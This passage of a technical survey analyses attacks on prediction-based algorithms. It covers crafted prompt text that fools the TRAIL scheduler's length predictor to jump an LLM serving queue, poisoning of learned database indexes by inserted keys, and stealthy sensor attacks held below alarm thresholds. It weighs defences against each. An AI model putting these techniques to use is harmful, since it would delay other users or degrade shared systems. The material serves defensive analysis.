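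They tried this on four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For instructions from the Alpaca dataset, it cut the predicted length by an average of 72.6% to 83.4%, depending on the model. For UltraChat, a set of open-ended conversations, the average cut was only 7% to 33%. Users may not need full access to the model, because text prepared against Llama-3-8B reduced the predictions for Mistral-7B by 59% on average. Text prepared against Mistral-7B reduced the predictions for Llama-3-8B by 25%.

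A more accurate predictor did not stop the attack. The original predicted only about 105 tokens on average for Llama-3-8B answers that averaged 426. Dai and colleagues trained a new predictor on the model's own answers, and its average error on ordinary test requests was only 49 tokens. The attack still lowered the new predictor's mean prediction from 416 tokens to 48, while the answers averaged 346.

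TRAIL updates its predictions during generation, which should correct some of the error an attack causes. Among answers of at least 256 tokens, the attack's effect on the prediction shrank from 95 tokens at the start to 45 after 64 tokens and 20 after 256. But the correction may come too late because TRAIL limits when a request can be paused. At the default setting, a request initially predicted to run 105 tokens can be paused only during its first 84. If an attack lowers that prediction to 15, the request can be paused only during its first 12.

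Dai and colleagues measured the effect on waiting times by running five workloads with and without the attack, using Llama-3-8B on one GPU. Each workload had 20 ordinary requests and 5 from the attacker. When the server could handle 16 requests at once, the attacker's requests finished 1.53 times faster on average and moved up about four and a half places out of 25. When it could handle 64, enough to run all 25 at once, they still finished 1.33 times faster.

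That second result suggests a cause other than queue-jumping. The added text also made the answers shorter, and shorter answers finish sooner under any scheduler. Separate runs with 16 slots help distinguish the two effects.

| What the attack changed | Scheduler | Attacker's speed-up | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and prediction | By prediction | 1.43 | 0.99–1.88 |
| Prediction only | By prediction | 1.10 | 1.01–1.19 |
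| Text only | By prediction | 1.18 | 0.93–1.43 |
| Text and prediction | By arrival | 1.22 | 0.99–1.44 |
| Text and prediction, all answers 512 tokens long | By prediction | 1.05 | 0.92–1.18 |

The attacker still got a speed-up of 1.22 under a first-come, first-served scheduler, which ignores the prediction. The false prediction alone gave a speed-up of 1.10. The intervals are wide because there were only five workloads, but much of the headline figure probably comes from shorter answers.

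The attacker also gets worse answers. Without the attack, a language model acting as judge preferred Llama-3-8B's answers to the Alpaca instructions over the dataset's reference answers 84% of the time. The attack cut this to 23%. The other three models lost between 15 and 31 percentage points. Stopping the search early, at a smaller cut in the predicted length, made the answers even worse. Asking for a concise, good answer shortened the average answer from 455 tokens to 345 and won 90.5% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues did not time these requests, but a user who wants a quick and useful answer might do about as well by asking for a short one as by using the attack.

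The attack makes more sense for someone who doesn't need the answer and wants to slow others down, but the evidence of harm to others is weaker. With 16 slots, 43% of ordinary requests finished later under attack, and the 95th-percentile slowdown was 1.45, but the average completion time for ordinary requests hardly changed. In another run, the search failed and raised the predicted lengths, which moved the attacker's requests back in the queue. Yet 55% of ordinary requests still finished later, with a 95th-percentile slowdown of 1.44, so these delay figures seem to include a lot of normal variation between runs.

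### Minimum predictions and coarse groups

Dai and colleagues tested two defences that alter the predictions before the scheduler uses them. One raises any prediction below a minimum to that minimum. The other rounds every prediction up to a multiple of some width, which puts requests into coarse groups. The results below are for 16 slots, and each defence has its own undefended comparison run.

| Defence | Attacker's speed-up | Places gained, out of 25 | Slowdown of ordinary requests, 95th percentile | Ordinary requests delayed |
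|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison for minimums) | 1.43 | 3.6 | 1.35 | 37% |
| Minimum of 80 tokens | 1.36 | 3.2 | 1.26 | 27% |
| Minimum of 120 tokens | 1.20 | 2.7 | 1.22 | 59% |
| None (comparison for groups) | 1.42 | 3.8 | 1.43 | 55% |
| Groups of 32 tokens | 1.42 | 3.9 | 1.38 | 51% |
| Groups of 64 tokens | 1.35 | 3.2 | 1.21 | 40% |
| Groups of 128 tokens | 1.25 | 2.2 | 1.13 | 44% |

The higher minimum shortened the worst delays but delayed more users, 59% compared with 37% without a defence. This increase may be partly chance, because the two undefended runs differ by 18 percentage points. The widest groups look like the best option here. They reduced the attacker's speed-up to 1.25, close to the 1.22 the attacker got when the scheduler ignored predictions.

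Wide groups work because they round the false prediction and the original to the same value. A typical attack lowered a prediction from about 105 tokens to 15, and groups of 128 tokens round both up to 128. But the scheduler also loses most of the information about length in honest predictions.

Grouping did little harm in these experiments because the predictor was so poor. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual answer lengths was only 0.15 on the Alpaca requests, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Grouping would do more harm to a service with a better predictor, and may protect it less. For the predictor trained on the model's own answers, the attack lowered the average prediction from 416 tokens to 48. Groups of 128 tokens would round these up to 512 and 128, so the attacker would still have a large advantage.

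Dai and colleagues also suggest giving weight to time already spent waiting, or reserving part of the service for queued requests, but they did not test either. Reserving service could help, since the reserved share in the 4-robust rule limits every job's wait whatever the predictions are.

### Rules that make honesty the best choice

Another approach is to remove the reason to lie. A scheduler is strategy-proof if no user can benefit from misrepresenting their job. Sharing a machine equally is strategy-proof with respect to job length, because it doesn't use length, but it gives up the benefit of predictions.

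Training a scheduler to perform well does not make it strategy-proof. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) built a tool that either proves a property for a defined set of inputs or finds a counterexample. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, they applied it to Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computing clusters using features such as the average duration of a job's tasks. Decima was strategy-proof in many of the cases they checked, but not all, and it has no competitive guarantee.

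Mechanism design studies how to get honest reports from people with private information. A mechanism decides who gets what and who pays what, and it is truthful if an honest report is a participant's best choice whatever the others report. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (2022) and Xu and Lu's *Mechanism Design with Predictions* (2022) added predictions of the private information to such mechanisms while keeping them truthful.

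In an auction of one item with bids between 1 and 100, past bids might suggest that the most interested bidder values the item at 80. A seller who demands 80 does as well as possible if the prediction is exact. If the true value is 79, the sale falls through and the seller may get as little as 1 from someone else. Xu and Lu propose demanding less, for example 40, so that a moderate error doesn't stop the sale. The bidder cannot lower this price by bidding less today, so bidding honestly is still the best choice. A bidder who expects to return might bid low today to lower future predictions, and a proof about a single auction does not cover that.

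Adding a fallback can remove truthfulness, even when both methods are truthful on their own. Xu and Lu explain that a participant who would do better under the classical mechanism may misreport to make the prediction look wrong. In the same auction, suppose a rival bids 10. The prediction-based method offers the item to the favoured bidder for 40. If that bidder's bid is more than 20 away from the predicted 80, the seller falls back to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the favoured bidder's true value is 80, an honest bid wins the item for 40, but a bid of 50 triggers the fallback and wins it for 10.

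The seller could restore truthfulness by always charging the lowest bid that would have won. Here the favoured bidder wins with any bid above 10, so the price would have to be 10 and the extra revenue from the prediction would disappear. Zhao and colleagues conclude that combining mechanisms preserves truthfulness only if the selection rule and payments prevent participants from manipulating which mechanism runs.

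Truthfulness also makes good guarantees harder to obtain. *Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions* (2022) studies how to assign jobs to n machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible, when the machines' owners may misreport how long each job would take them. Its truthful mechanism is 6-consistent and 2n-robust, while a classical truthful mechanism without predictions achieves a ratio of n. With ten machines, the finishing time is therefore at most 6 times the optimum if the predictions are right and 20 times in the worst case, compared with 10 times for the classical mechanism. The paper also proves that any deterministic truthful mechanism that is optimal under exact predictions has an unbounded worst-case ratio. These results do not apply directly to TRAIL, because its strategic participants are the users rather than the machines.

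*Truthful Online Scheduling of Cloud Workloads under Uncertainty* (2022) guarantees only approximate truthfulness for cloud users who submit jobs with deadlines. A user can gain at most 2μH by lying, where μ bounds the error in the scheduler's estimate of a job's chance of success. Job values range from 1 to H. If μ is 0.01 and H is 100, the limit is 2, which is 2% of the most valuable job's value but twice the least valuable job's.

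*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model service in which users bid for priority. Each user pays for the loss their bids impose on others, which makes an honest bid optimal within a batch of requests. In the paper's experiments, this increased the total value users got from their places in the queue by 12% to 18.6% when values were independent across requests, with almost no change in average time to the first token.

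The auction ignores predicted lengths, so users gain nothing by falsifying them, but the service also loses the benefit of running short requests first. Payments depend on places in the queue, not processing time. In the eleven-job example, suppose the other ten users each bid 1 for moving from the back to the front. Whoever outbids them and goes first pushes each of them back by a tenth of the queue and pays 1 in total. The owner of the long job pays the same as the owner of a short one would, even though the long job delays everyone else ten times as long. The proof also assumes that users care only about their own service and payments, so it does not apply to someone willing to pay to delay others.

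## Attackers with a limited budget

A robustness bound is the same whether an attacker can shift a forecast by one day or replace it altogether. Operators can often limit how much an attacker changes, for instance by restricting how many records one account may add. Smoothness can then give a tighter bound, because it ties the algorithm's performance to the size of the prediction error, but only if the attacker's budget also limits that error.

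### What a small budget buys in ski rental

If an attacker cannot push the prediction error η above b, the ratio cannot exceed f(b), where f is the smoothness bound. For the skier with B=100 and λ=1/2, the tightened bound from Benomar and Perchet is f(η) = 1.5+1.5·η/OPT, which reaches the robustness bound of 3 when η equals the optimal cost OPT. The limit b has to include the error the forecast would have without an attack. If the forecast is already 20 days off and the attacker can shift it by another 10, the operator has to plan for an error of 30 days.

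Because the bound starts at the consistency ratio of 1.5, a very small change to the forecast can do damage that the bound doesn't reveal. In the earlier example of a 99-day season with a forecast of 100 days, the skier pays 149, which is within the bound of 150. With an exact forecast the skier would have paid only 99, so an attacker with a budget of one day can raise the cost by about half.

How often this matters depends on how long the seasons are. Suppose again that every length from 1 to 400 days is equally likely. The forecasts are exact until the attacker changes them, and the attacker knows each season's length.

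| Attack budget (days) | Average cost under the best attack | Average cost the smoothness bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124 | 131 |
| 10 | 126 | 146 |
| 50 | 134 | 202 |
| 100 | 137 | 263 |
| 200 | 174 | 263 |
| 301 or more | 212 | 263 |

A 10-day budget does harm only in seasons of 90 to 99 days. The most expensive mistake, paying 299 instead of 149, happens only when a season lasts at least 200 days and the attacker lowers its forecast below 100. Cutting the attacker's budget from 200 days to 100 therefore saves the operator 37 on average, while cutting it from 100 to 50 saves only 3. The theorem's bound does not reflect this difference. At a budget of 100 days, it has already reached the robustness cap, although the real cost has risen by only 10%.

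### From readings and keys to error units

An attacker's budget usually limits how many readings it can alter, tokens it can add or keys it can insert, not how many days off a forecast can be. A smoothness theorem therefore applies to such attackers only after someone proves how much prediction error each altered reading, added token or inserted key can cause.

Simple arithmetic sometimes shows how far an attacker can move a prediction. If the season forecast is the mean of 30 readings, each between 0 and 400 days, one altered reading can move it by up to 13.3 days, which is enough to break a 10-day limit on the error. If the forecast is the median, one altered reading can move it only as far as a neighbouring reading, which is usually much less. Large neural networks don't allow such a simple calculation. Dai and colleagues used experiments, not a proven bound, to find how far added text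 could lower the TRAIL scheduler's predictions.

The way a theorem measures error also matters. Zhao and colleagues point out that some measures add up the errors in all predictions while others take only the largest, so the resulting bounds are not comparable. In caching, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii add up the gaps between predicted and actual request times. An attacker who changes a single prediction from 5 steps ahead to a million adds almost a million to this total, though the immediate effect may be one badly chosen eviction. An attacker with a budget of one altered prediction can therefore make the measured error so large that the smoothness bound is useless.

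Searching a sorted list with a predicted distribution of queries is a better case. Zhao and colleagues describe an algorithm whose expected number of steps grows with log η, where η is the earth mover's distance, the amount of misplaced probability multiplied by how far it has to move. Suppose the system learns the distribution from a query log, the list has a million entries and 1% of the log is fake. The fake queries can misplace at most 1% of the probability by at most a million positions, so η is at most 10,000 and its base-2 logarithm is about 13. Ordinary binary search takes about 20 steps, though this comparison ignores the constant factor in the theorem. A limit on fake queries therefore does limit η, but small attacks can have a disproportionate effect because the bound is logarithmic. With only 0.01% fake queries, log η can still be almost 7.

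### When a tiny error is enough

Some algorithms offer no useful protection against an attacker with even the smallest budget. *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proves this for one-way trading. A trader has one dollar to convert into euros and sees a sequence of exchange rates between 1 and a known maximum M. The trader converts some fraction of the dollar at each rate and whatever is left at the last one. In hindsight, the best plan is to convert everything at the highest rate.

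With M=100 and no forecast, the best guaranteed ratio is about 3.63. Suppose instead that the trader has a forecast that the rate will peak at 100 and uses a Pareto-optimal algorithm with a robustness of 5, meaning that no other algorithm with the same robustness has better consistency. To gain the most from a correct forecast, the trader converts only enough on the way up to end with a fifth of the peak if the rate crashes to 1. This uses about 64% of the dollar by the time the rate approaches 100. If the rate reaches 100, the trader converts the rest and ends with about 55 euros, a ratio of 1.80. If it peaks at 99.99 and crashes, the trader ends with 20 euros, a ratio of 5.

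An attacker who changes a correct forecast of 99.99 to 100 can cost the trader about 35 euros and leave them worse off than a trader who ignores forecasts. Elenter and colleagues show that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for this problem is brittle in this way. The attack works only if the rate climbs gradually and then collapses. If the rate fell only to 80 before trading ended, the trader would have about 48 euros. Elenter and colleagues say that this worst case doesn't arise in real markets, and they design a Pareto-optimal algorithm that earns more when the rates are less adverse.

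Their remedy for brittleness is a profile, in which the user divides the possible peaks into intervals and sets a maximum ratio for each. The limits are tightest around the forecast and looser further away. A fast test determines whether any algorithm can meet the profile and, if one can, produces a trading plan. If none can, the user can scale up all the limits together until one can.

Suppose the forecast is 100, and the trader wants one limit on the ratio for all peaks from 90 to 100 and accepts a ratio of 5 below that. The test gives an achievable limit of about 1.92. The trader now earns 52 euros instead of 55 if the forecast is exact, but also earns 52 instead of 20 if the peak is 99.99. That seems well worth it if the attacker can shift the forecast by at most 10. With this profile, the ratio still jumps to 5 at a peak of 89.99, but this attacker can't cause an error that large. With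 more intervals, the trader could replace the jump with several smaller ones.

### The price of smoothness

Later work asks how much consistency or robustness an algorithm has to give up to become smooth, and the answer differs between problems.

In line search, a searcher looks for a target hidden somewhere to the left or right, turning back at greater and greater distances. In the classical method, the searcher doubles the distance each time and walks at most 9 times the distance to the target. Given a forecast of the target's position, the searcher can choose the turning points so that one falls there. The searcher then walks at most 3 times the distance to the target if the forecast is exact, and at most 9 times otherwise. Benomar and Perchet show that this algorithm is brittle in one direction. If the target is just beyond the forecast position, the searcher turns back just before reaching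 it and makes a full trip to the other side before returning, whereas a forecast that is slightly too far does almost no harm.

An operator who knows the attacker's budget can add a margin to the forecast. If the searcher walks 5% past the forecast position before turning, the ratio is 3.1 with an exact forecast and stays at or below 3.1 for any understatement of up to about 4.8%. Beyond that it jumps to almost 9. Benomar and Perchet instead extend the forecast by a random percentage. At a middle setting, the expected ratio is at most 4 for an exact forecast, and this bound rises gradually, to 4.24 for a 1% understatement and 6.4 for a 10% one. The ratio never exceeds 9. The random margin gives a higher expected ratio when the forecast is good, and is worth considering mainly when the operator is unsure of the attacker's budget.

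In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) object that algorithms with a fixed tolerance for error, like the 5% margin, do worse when predictions are accurate and require someone to choose the tolerance. They propose comparing each algorithm with an ideal one that knows the input but must keep the same robustness. The designer gives each size of error a weight and picks the algorithm with the smallest weighted gap from the ideal. For a limited attacker, the designer could give weight only to errors the attacker can cause. They also propose a risk measure that averages over the worst share of outcomes, but it treats the prediction as a probability distribution over the true value, and an attacker can falsify that distribution.

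In one-max search, where a trader must sell everything at a single price, an algorithm can be smooth without losing consistency or robustness. The earlier Pareto-optimal algorithm was brittle, and Benomar and Perchet first fixed this with a random threshold that weakened both guarantees. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a deterministic rule that is both Pareto-optimal and smooth. The trader accepts the first price above a threshold that rises steadily with the predicted maximum, instead of jumping at one predicted value as the old threshold did.

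How fast the new guarantee weakens as the prediction gets worse depends on how much the trader trusts the prediction, where a smaller λ means more trust. If prices lie between 1 and 100 and the prediction is off by a factor of E, the ratio is at most the smaller of 100^(λ/2)·E^s and the robustness bound 100^(1−λ/2), where s is the larger of 2/λ−2 and 1.

| λ | Consistency | Robustness | Exponent s | Bound if the prediction is off by a factor of 1.1 | Bound if it is off by a factor of 1.5 |
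|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 2 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 1/4 | 1.8 | 56.2 | 6 | 3.2 | 20.3 |
| 1/10 | 1.3 | 79.4 | 18 | 7.0 | 79.4 |

A trader who looks only at consistency would choose λ=1/10. But the lowest bound in the table is at λ=1/4 if an attacker can distort the prediction by a factor of 1.1, and at λ=1/2 if the factor is 1.5. The trader should therefore consider the attack budget when deciding how much to trust the prediction. Benomar and colleagues prove that for λ up to 2/3, no deterministic algorithm with the same consistency and robustness can have a smaller exponent.

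### Keys planted before a learned index is built

An attacker who is allowed to add records to a learned database index has a natural budget, the number of keys inserted. Sato and colleagues prove that each key inserted into a PGM-index adds at most one line segment, so the budget limits the damage, measured in added segments.

Inserting a key adds at most one segment. If the new key falls between two segments, it can have its own. If it falls inside one, the index can split that segment at the new key and raise the right-hand line by one position, because every later key has moved up by one. One of the two halves can also cover the new key if the error limit ε is at least 1/2, which is always true in a PGM-index. For some datasets, every inserted key does add a segment, so no smaller bound holds for all data.

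For a particular dataset the rule can be very pessimistic, so Sato and colleagues also use the keys to compute an upper bound on the number of segments that any attack within the budget can produce. They divide the keys into blocks and fix the slope of the line in each, which can only increase the number of segments. They also let the attacker insert duplicates, which the real attacker cannot do. For each block, they calculate the most segments that a given number of inserted keys could create, then divide the budget among the blocks to maximize the total.

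YCSB, a benchmark of 200 million user IDs, needs only 663 segments when ε=128. Four numbers describe the damage an attacker could do by adding 10% more keys.

| Source of the figure | Segments |
|---|---|
| Attack by Sato and colleagues | 79,800 |
| Upper bound computed for this dataset | 130,000 |
| Worst-case guarantee for 220 million keys | 859,000 |
| One new segment per inserted key | 20 million |

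The general conversion is weaker here than the index's ordinary worst-case guarantee, which ignores the budget. It is stronger only when the attacker inserts fewer than about 780,000 keys, or 0.4%. The bound for the dataset is far more useful. Across the nine datasets in the study, it was at most 1.92 times what the attack achieved, so the attack always reached at least 52% of the maximum possible. An operator can compute such a bound before deployment and set aside enough memory, but would need to recompute it as the legitimate data changes.

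Sato and colleagues' headline figure of 120 times more segments comes from YCSB, and the other datasets grew much less.

| Dataset | Segments before | Segments after 10% more keys | Increase | Inserted keys per extra segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 256,000 | 374,000 | 1.46× | 170 |
| Amzn | 268,000 | 670,000 | 2.5× | 200 |
| Longitudes | 13,700 | 92,400 | 6.73× | 250 |
| YCSB | 663 | 79,800 | 120× | 250 |

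The last column varies much less than the increase does. The experiments suggest that this is because shortening one segment as far as possible takes about 2ε+1 keys, or 257 here, and further keys achieve little. The attacker therefore needs a similar number of keys per segment everywhere, and the increase is largest where the original index was smallest.

The same effect makes larger values of ε look more dangerous than they are. On YCSB, the attack enlarges the index 11.6 times at ε=16 and 120 times at ε=128. But the attacked index has only 79,800 segments at ε=128, compared with 810,000 at ε=16. A larger ε gives a smaller index both before and after the attack, but requires a longer search around each predicted position.

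This attack is much more effective when the attacker knows the legitimate keys. Adding 10% random keys roughly doubled the size of the index on YCSB but increased it by at most 2% on the other real datasets. Knowing ε also helps, but the attack remains effective with a wrong guess. Finding the keys to insert took between 1 and 15 hours on one computer, which is feasible for an attacker who can prepare in advance. They are hard to filter out afterwards because the attack places them right next to legitimate keys, where they don't look like outliers.

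On YCSB, the attack removed almost all of the PGM-index's speed advantage over a B+-tree, even though its worst-case guarantee still held. Lookups slowed from about 0.65 to 0.79 microseconds, compared with 0.80 for the B+-tree. The index also grew from about 0.01 to 1.2 megabytes, but this was still far less than the B+-tree's 15.6. An operator who chose the PGM-index for its small size would still be better off with it after the attack, but would run short of memory if they had provisioned only a few times its normal size.

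### Keys inserted while the index is running

No theorem links the prediction error of the adaptive index ALEX to its running time, so only experiments can show how much an attacker with a given budget can slow it down. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, the attacker could add between 5% and 20% of the original number of keys. Planting them before the index was built had almost no effect, but inserting them in batches during operation slowed lookups by up to 2.8 times. The planted keys were chosen to make the model of the data less accurate, and ALEX seems to tolerate this kind of error well. Keys that arrive later fill the gaps ALEX leaves for new data and force it to expand or split parts of its structure.

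Knowing the structure helped surprisingly little. One attacker could see it and inserted keys beside the longest full stretch in its largest node. Another inserted random keys from the overall range and never looked at the results. The informed attacker's damage peaked slightly higher, but by the end the uninformed one had often done as much damage or more. This makes the attack easier to carry out, but it is also unclear how much of the slowdown is due to malice, because random insertions might resemble ordinary growth, and the study acknowledges that skewed but innocent data can have similar effects. The slowdown was smallest on the Facebook data, where the inserted keys landed in a narrow part of the sorted order.

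An older study, *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng, 2023), found far worse behaviour in the same index. When the index started with 10 million keys, inserting between 423 and 692 copies of a single key used up all the memory on machines with 64 to 384 gigabytes. The attacker did not need to know any of the existing keys, but the database had to accept duplicates.

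The attack exploits the way ALEX repairs slow nodes. Many copies of a key in one node slow down searches and insertions there, so ALEX splits the node. The split halves the range of possible keys, not the set of stored keys, so every copy ends up in the same half. That half is still too slow, and ALEX splits it again. Each split can double the list of pointers in the node above, and the splitting continues until the memory runs out. On a 256-gigabyte machine, the 472nd copy set off this repeated splitting, which then used up 0.84 gigabytes a second.

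The damage to ALEX doesn't grow in proportion to the number of duplicate keys inserted. The database works until one more copy crashes it, so measurements at smaller budgets would not have revealed the problem. On one dataset, Yang and colleagues also ran an attack by Schuster and colleagues, which inserted 200 million keys and raised memory use to only about 5 gigabytes. The duplicate-key attack exhausted the memory with fewer than 600 keys. The failure of one attack, even with a huge budget, is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from other attacks with the same budget.

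Yang and colleagues also report a slowdown of up to 1,641 times, but for a modified ALEX that expands a slow node instead of splitting it. This change stops the memory attack but exposes the index to another, in which clusters of consecutive keys force it to retrain its models repeatedly. Against the original ALEX, this second attack reduced throughput by a factor of 2.1 to 8.8 when half the operations were insertions, and by a factor of up to 12 when 10% were. On two of the four datasets, the original ran out of memory before they could measure its speed.

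These slowdowns are larger than the 2.8 times in the newer study partly because the two studies measured different things. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* timed only lookups, between batches of insertions, while Yang and colleagues timed the whole workload, including insertions and retraining. Inside knowledge also mattered more in their experiments. Attackers who knew the keys or their distribution slowed the modified index by at least 31 times on write-heavy workloads, while the results for uninformed attackers were weaker and more erratic on three of the four datasets. The newer finding that knowledge hardly helps is therefore probably reliable only for lookup times.

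### Theorems that count corrupted inputs

Another way to avoid the conversion problem is to put the attacker's budget into the theorem from the start. *Online Algorithms with a Sample* (Hebbar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for algorithms that see a random sample of their input in advance. The attacker may look at the whole sample and then replace any k of its entries.

One of the problems studied is set cover. For example, a company has to serve neighbourhoods as orders arrive by opening depots, each of which has a cost and covers several neighbourhoods. There are n neighbourhoods and m possible depots, and the company sees a random fraction p of the neighbourhoods beforehand. If no one has tampered with this sample, the competitive ratio grows in proportion to log(1/p)·log m + log n. If the attacker replaces k entries in the sample, log(1/p) becomes log(k/p) and the rest stays the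 same.

The quantity k/p measures how much of the input the attacker can hide. In a 1% sample, each entry stands for about 100 neighbourhoods, so replacing 100 entries can hide about 10,000, which doubles the logarithm from log 100 to log 10,000. Replacing 10,000 entries, which is the whole sample if there are a million neighbourhoods, triples the original logarithm to log 1,000,000. The damage grows slowly with the budget, and Hebbar and colleagues prove that the dependence on k cannot be substantially improved.

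Their proof must cover an attacker who chooses the replacements after seeing the sample. Such an attacker could, for example, leave a neighbourhood in the sample only when all the other entries match a particular list, so the remaining entries are no longer random. The proof uses only the entries that the algorithm reads before it meets the first replacement. These are numerous enough to act as a smaller sample of about p/k of the input, and they are close to random for all but about k/p neighbourhoods.

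The theorem assumes that the sample was truly random before the attacker tampered with it and that it came from the input the algorithm is about to face. An operator would need to check both assumptions, and a log of last week's orders may not meet them. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who can influence which entries enter the sample. Because the bound leaves out constant factors, it shows how the cost grows with the number of corrupted entries, but an operator can't use it to calculate the maximum cost.

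Zhao and colleagues describe a different restriction, called ε-accurate advice, in which each prediction is correct with probability at least ε and may otherwise be anything. Each prediction must be right or wrong independently of the others, so the theorem does not apply to an attacker who chooses which predictions to corrupt. For example, an attacker who can falsify 50 predictions out of 1,000 will choose the 50 that do the most damage. The predictions are still 95% accurate on average, but their errors are no longer independent.

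## Attacks that stay below the switching threshold

A fallback rule has to tolerate some error, or the system would abandon its prediction at the first harmless mistake. An attacker who knows the switching threshold can keep the error just below it for as long as they like, even if their budget would allow much larger changes.

The caching algorithm Predictive Marker is a small example. With a 100-page cache, it uses the forecast to choose the first five evictions in each chain and evicts at random only after the fifth mistake. An attacker who controls the forecasts can therefore spoil all five evictions in every chain. This doesn't violate the theorem, whose bound of about 21 already counts the misses before the fallback.

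Designers of other systems often look at how large errors are in ordinary operation and set the threshold high enough to avoid needless switches. Random errors rarely come close to such a threshold, and they partly cancel out. An attacker can keep every error right at the threshold and in the same direction.

### Choosing k candidates with predicted values

Suppose an employer with k identical posts interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. A model has predicted each candidate's value from their CV, and the interview reveals the true value. Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Choice Secretary Problem with Predictions*, analyse a rule for this problem that Fujii and Yoshida had proposed earlier:

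1. Shortlist the k candidates with the highest predictions.
2. Accept shortlisted candidates and reject the others, as long as every prediction so far has been within a fraction θ of the true value.
3. At the first larger error, accept that candidate and switch permanently to a classical algorithm, which fills the remaining posts without using predictions.

For any θ below 1, the expected total value is at least a fraction 1−2θ−16/√k of the best possible total, whatever the predictions are. The bound guarantees nothing when this fraction is 0 or less.

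The term 2θ covers errors too small to cause a switch. If no error exceeds θ, the shortlisted candidates are worth at least (1−θ)/(1+θ) of the best k, which is never less than 1−2θ. The term 16/√k covers the loss from large errors. In the proof, 11/√k of this comes from the classical algorithm's own mistakes, 4/√k from a possible shortage of posts after the switch, and 1/√k from the large errors' effect on the shortlist.

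Yuan and colleagues set θ to 8/√k, or to 1/2 if that is smaller. From k=256 upwards, the guarantee then becomes 1−32/√k.

| Posts (k) | Threshold θ | Share kept if no error exceeds θ | Share kept under any predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With 1,024 posts or fewer, the theorem gives no worst-case protection. The employer still has a guarantee against an attacker who never triggers the switch, but that guarantee is weak when k is small because the threshold is so high.

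### Many small errors or one large one

Suppose an employer has k=10,000 posts to fill and switches to the fallback rule if any prediction is off by more than θ=0.08, or 8%. There are 10,000 candidates worth 100 each and another 10,000 worth 85.2 each. The attacker lowers the predictions for the better group to 92 and raises those for the weaker group to 92.01. Every error is within 8%, so the employer doesn't switch and fills every post from the weaker group. The total value is 85.2% of the optimum, essentially the worst possible result without a switch.

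This attack works only if many candidates are almost good enough. If the weaker group were worth 80 each, the attacker could raise their predictions only to 86.4, and the employer would still choose the better group. The loss also depends on what the attacker can change. Candidates who can inflate their own CVs but not damage anyone else's would have to be worth more than 92.6 to displace someone worth 100, so the loss could not exceed 7.4%.

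The opposite attack leaves every prediction exact except one. Suppose a weak candidate worth 10 has a false prediction of 20. The candidate is not on the shortlist, so the error would do no harm if the employer ignored it. Under the rule, however, the employer hires this candidate and permanently abandons the predictions.

After the switch, with q posts left, the classical algorithm's expected total is still at least 1−5/√q of the value of the best q remaining candidates. If the weak candidate arrives first, this bound is about 95%. If only 100 posts are left, the bound falls to 50%, but those are only 1% of all posts. Averaged over the random arrival order, the single false prediction reduces the employer's total by at most 3.3% of the optimum.

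An attacker who keeps every error below 8% would have to swap about 2,250 pairs of candidates, altering 4,500 predictions, to do as much damage as that one altered prediction. An attacker who can alter every prediction does more damage with small errors, which can cause the employer a loss of up to 14.8%.

Adding more large errors doesn't help the attacker much. If there are more than 100, at least one usually appears among the first 1% of candidates, so the employer runs the classical algorithm almost from the start. Yuan and colleagues prove that the expected total is then at least 92% of the optimum.

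A large error can weaken an attack that relies on small ones. If the attacker in the first example also makes one prediction badly wrong, the classical algorithm takes over, on average halfway through, and starts hiring from the better group. The employer then keeps at least 89% of the optimum, compared with 85.2% without the large error. Overshooting θ even once reduces the damage, so the attacker benefits from knowing it exactly. None of these attacks brings the total near the theorem's floor of 68%, which may be pessimistic.

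Yuan and colleagues also give a version of the rule that ignores harmless errors. It compares each candidate's true value with a cutoff, the lowest prediction on the shortlist. The employer switches only if someone on the shortlist is worth much less than the cutoff, or someone off it is worth much more. A weak candidate with a false prediction of 20 no longer triggers the switch. To trigger it, an attacker has to put a clearly unsuitable candidate on the shortlist or keep a clearly suitable one off it. The guarantee is unchanged. Small errors also do as much damage as before, because the attack on the two groups works just as well against this version.

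A lower threshold would reduce the damage from small errors. The general guarantee is highest at θ=0, where it is 84% for 10,000 posts, but the employer would then abandon the predictions at the slightest error. If ordinary errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1% and there are 20,000 candidates, the employer must set θ at about 5% to keep the chance of a needless switch down to about 1%. An attacker can then make every error five times as large as a typical one without causing a switch, which can make the employer lose up to 9.5% of the optimum.

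### How a false-alarm rate fixes the threshold

Industrial plants have the same problem with alarms. A controller relies on sensor readings, and an alarm signals that operators should stop trusting them. The alarm threshold therefore works like a switching threshold, although these systems have no proven competitive ratio.

*Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) simulates an attack on a chemical reactor. The attacker slowly lowers the reported liquid level, so the controller keeps adding liquid. The reactor overflows about 34 hours after the attack begins, and the alarm sounds only after the level has passed the safety limit.

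The alarm in that simulation is a chi-squared test, which Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017) describe in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*. An estimator uses a model of the plant to predict the next reading, and the residual is the received reading minus the predicted one. With one sensor, the test squares the residual, divides it by the residual's usual variance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold α. With several sensors, it combines their residuals into one number in a similar way.

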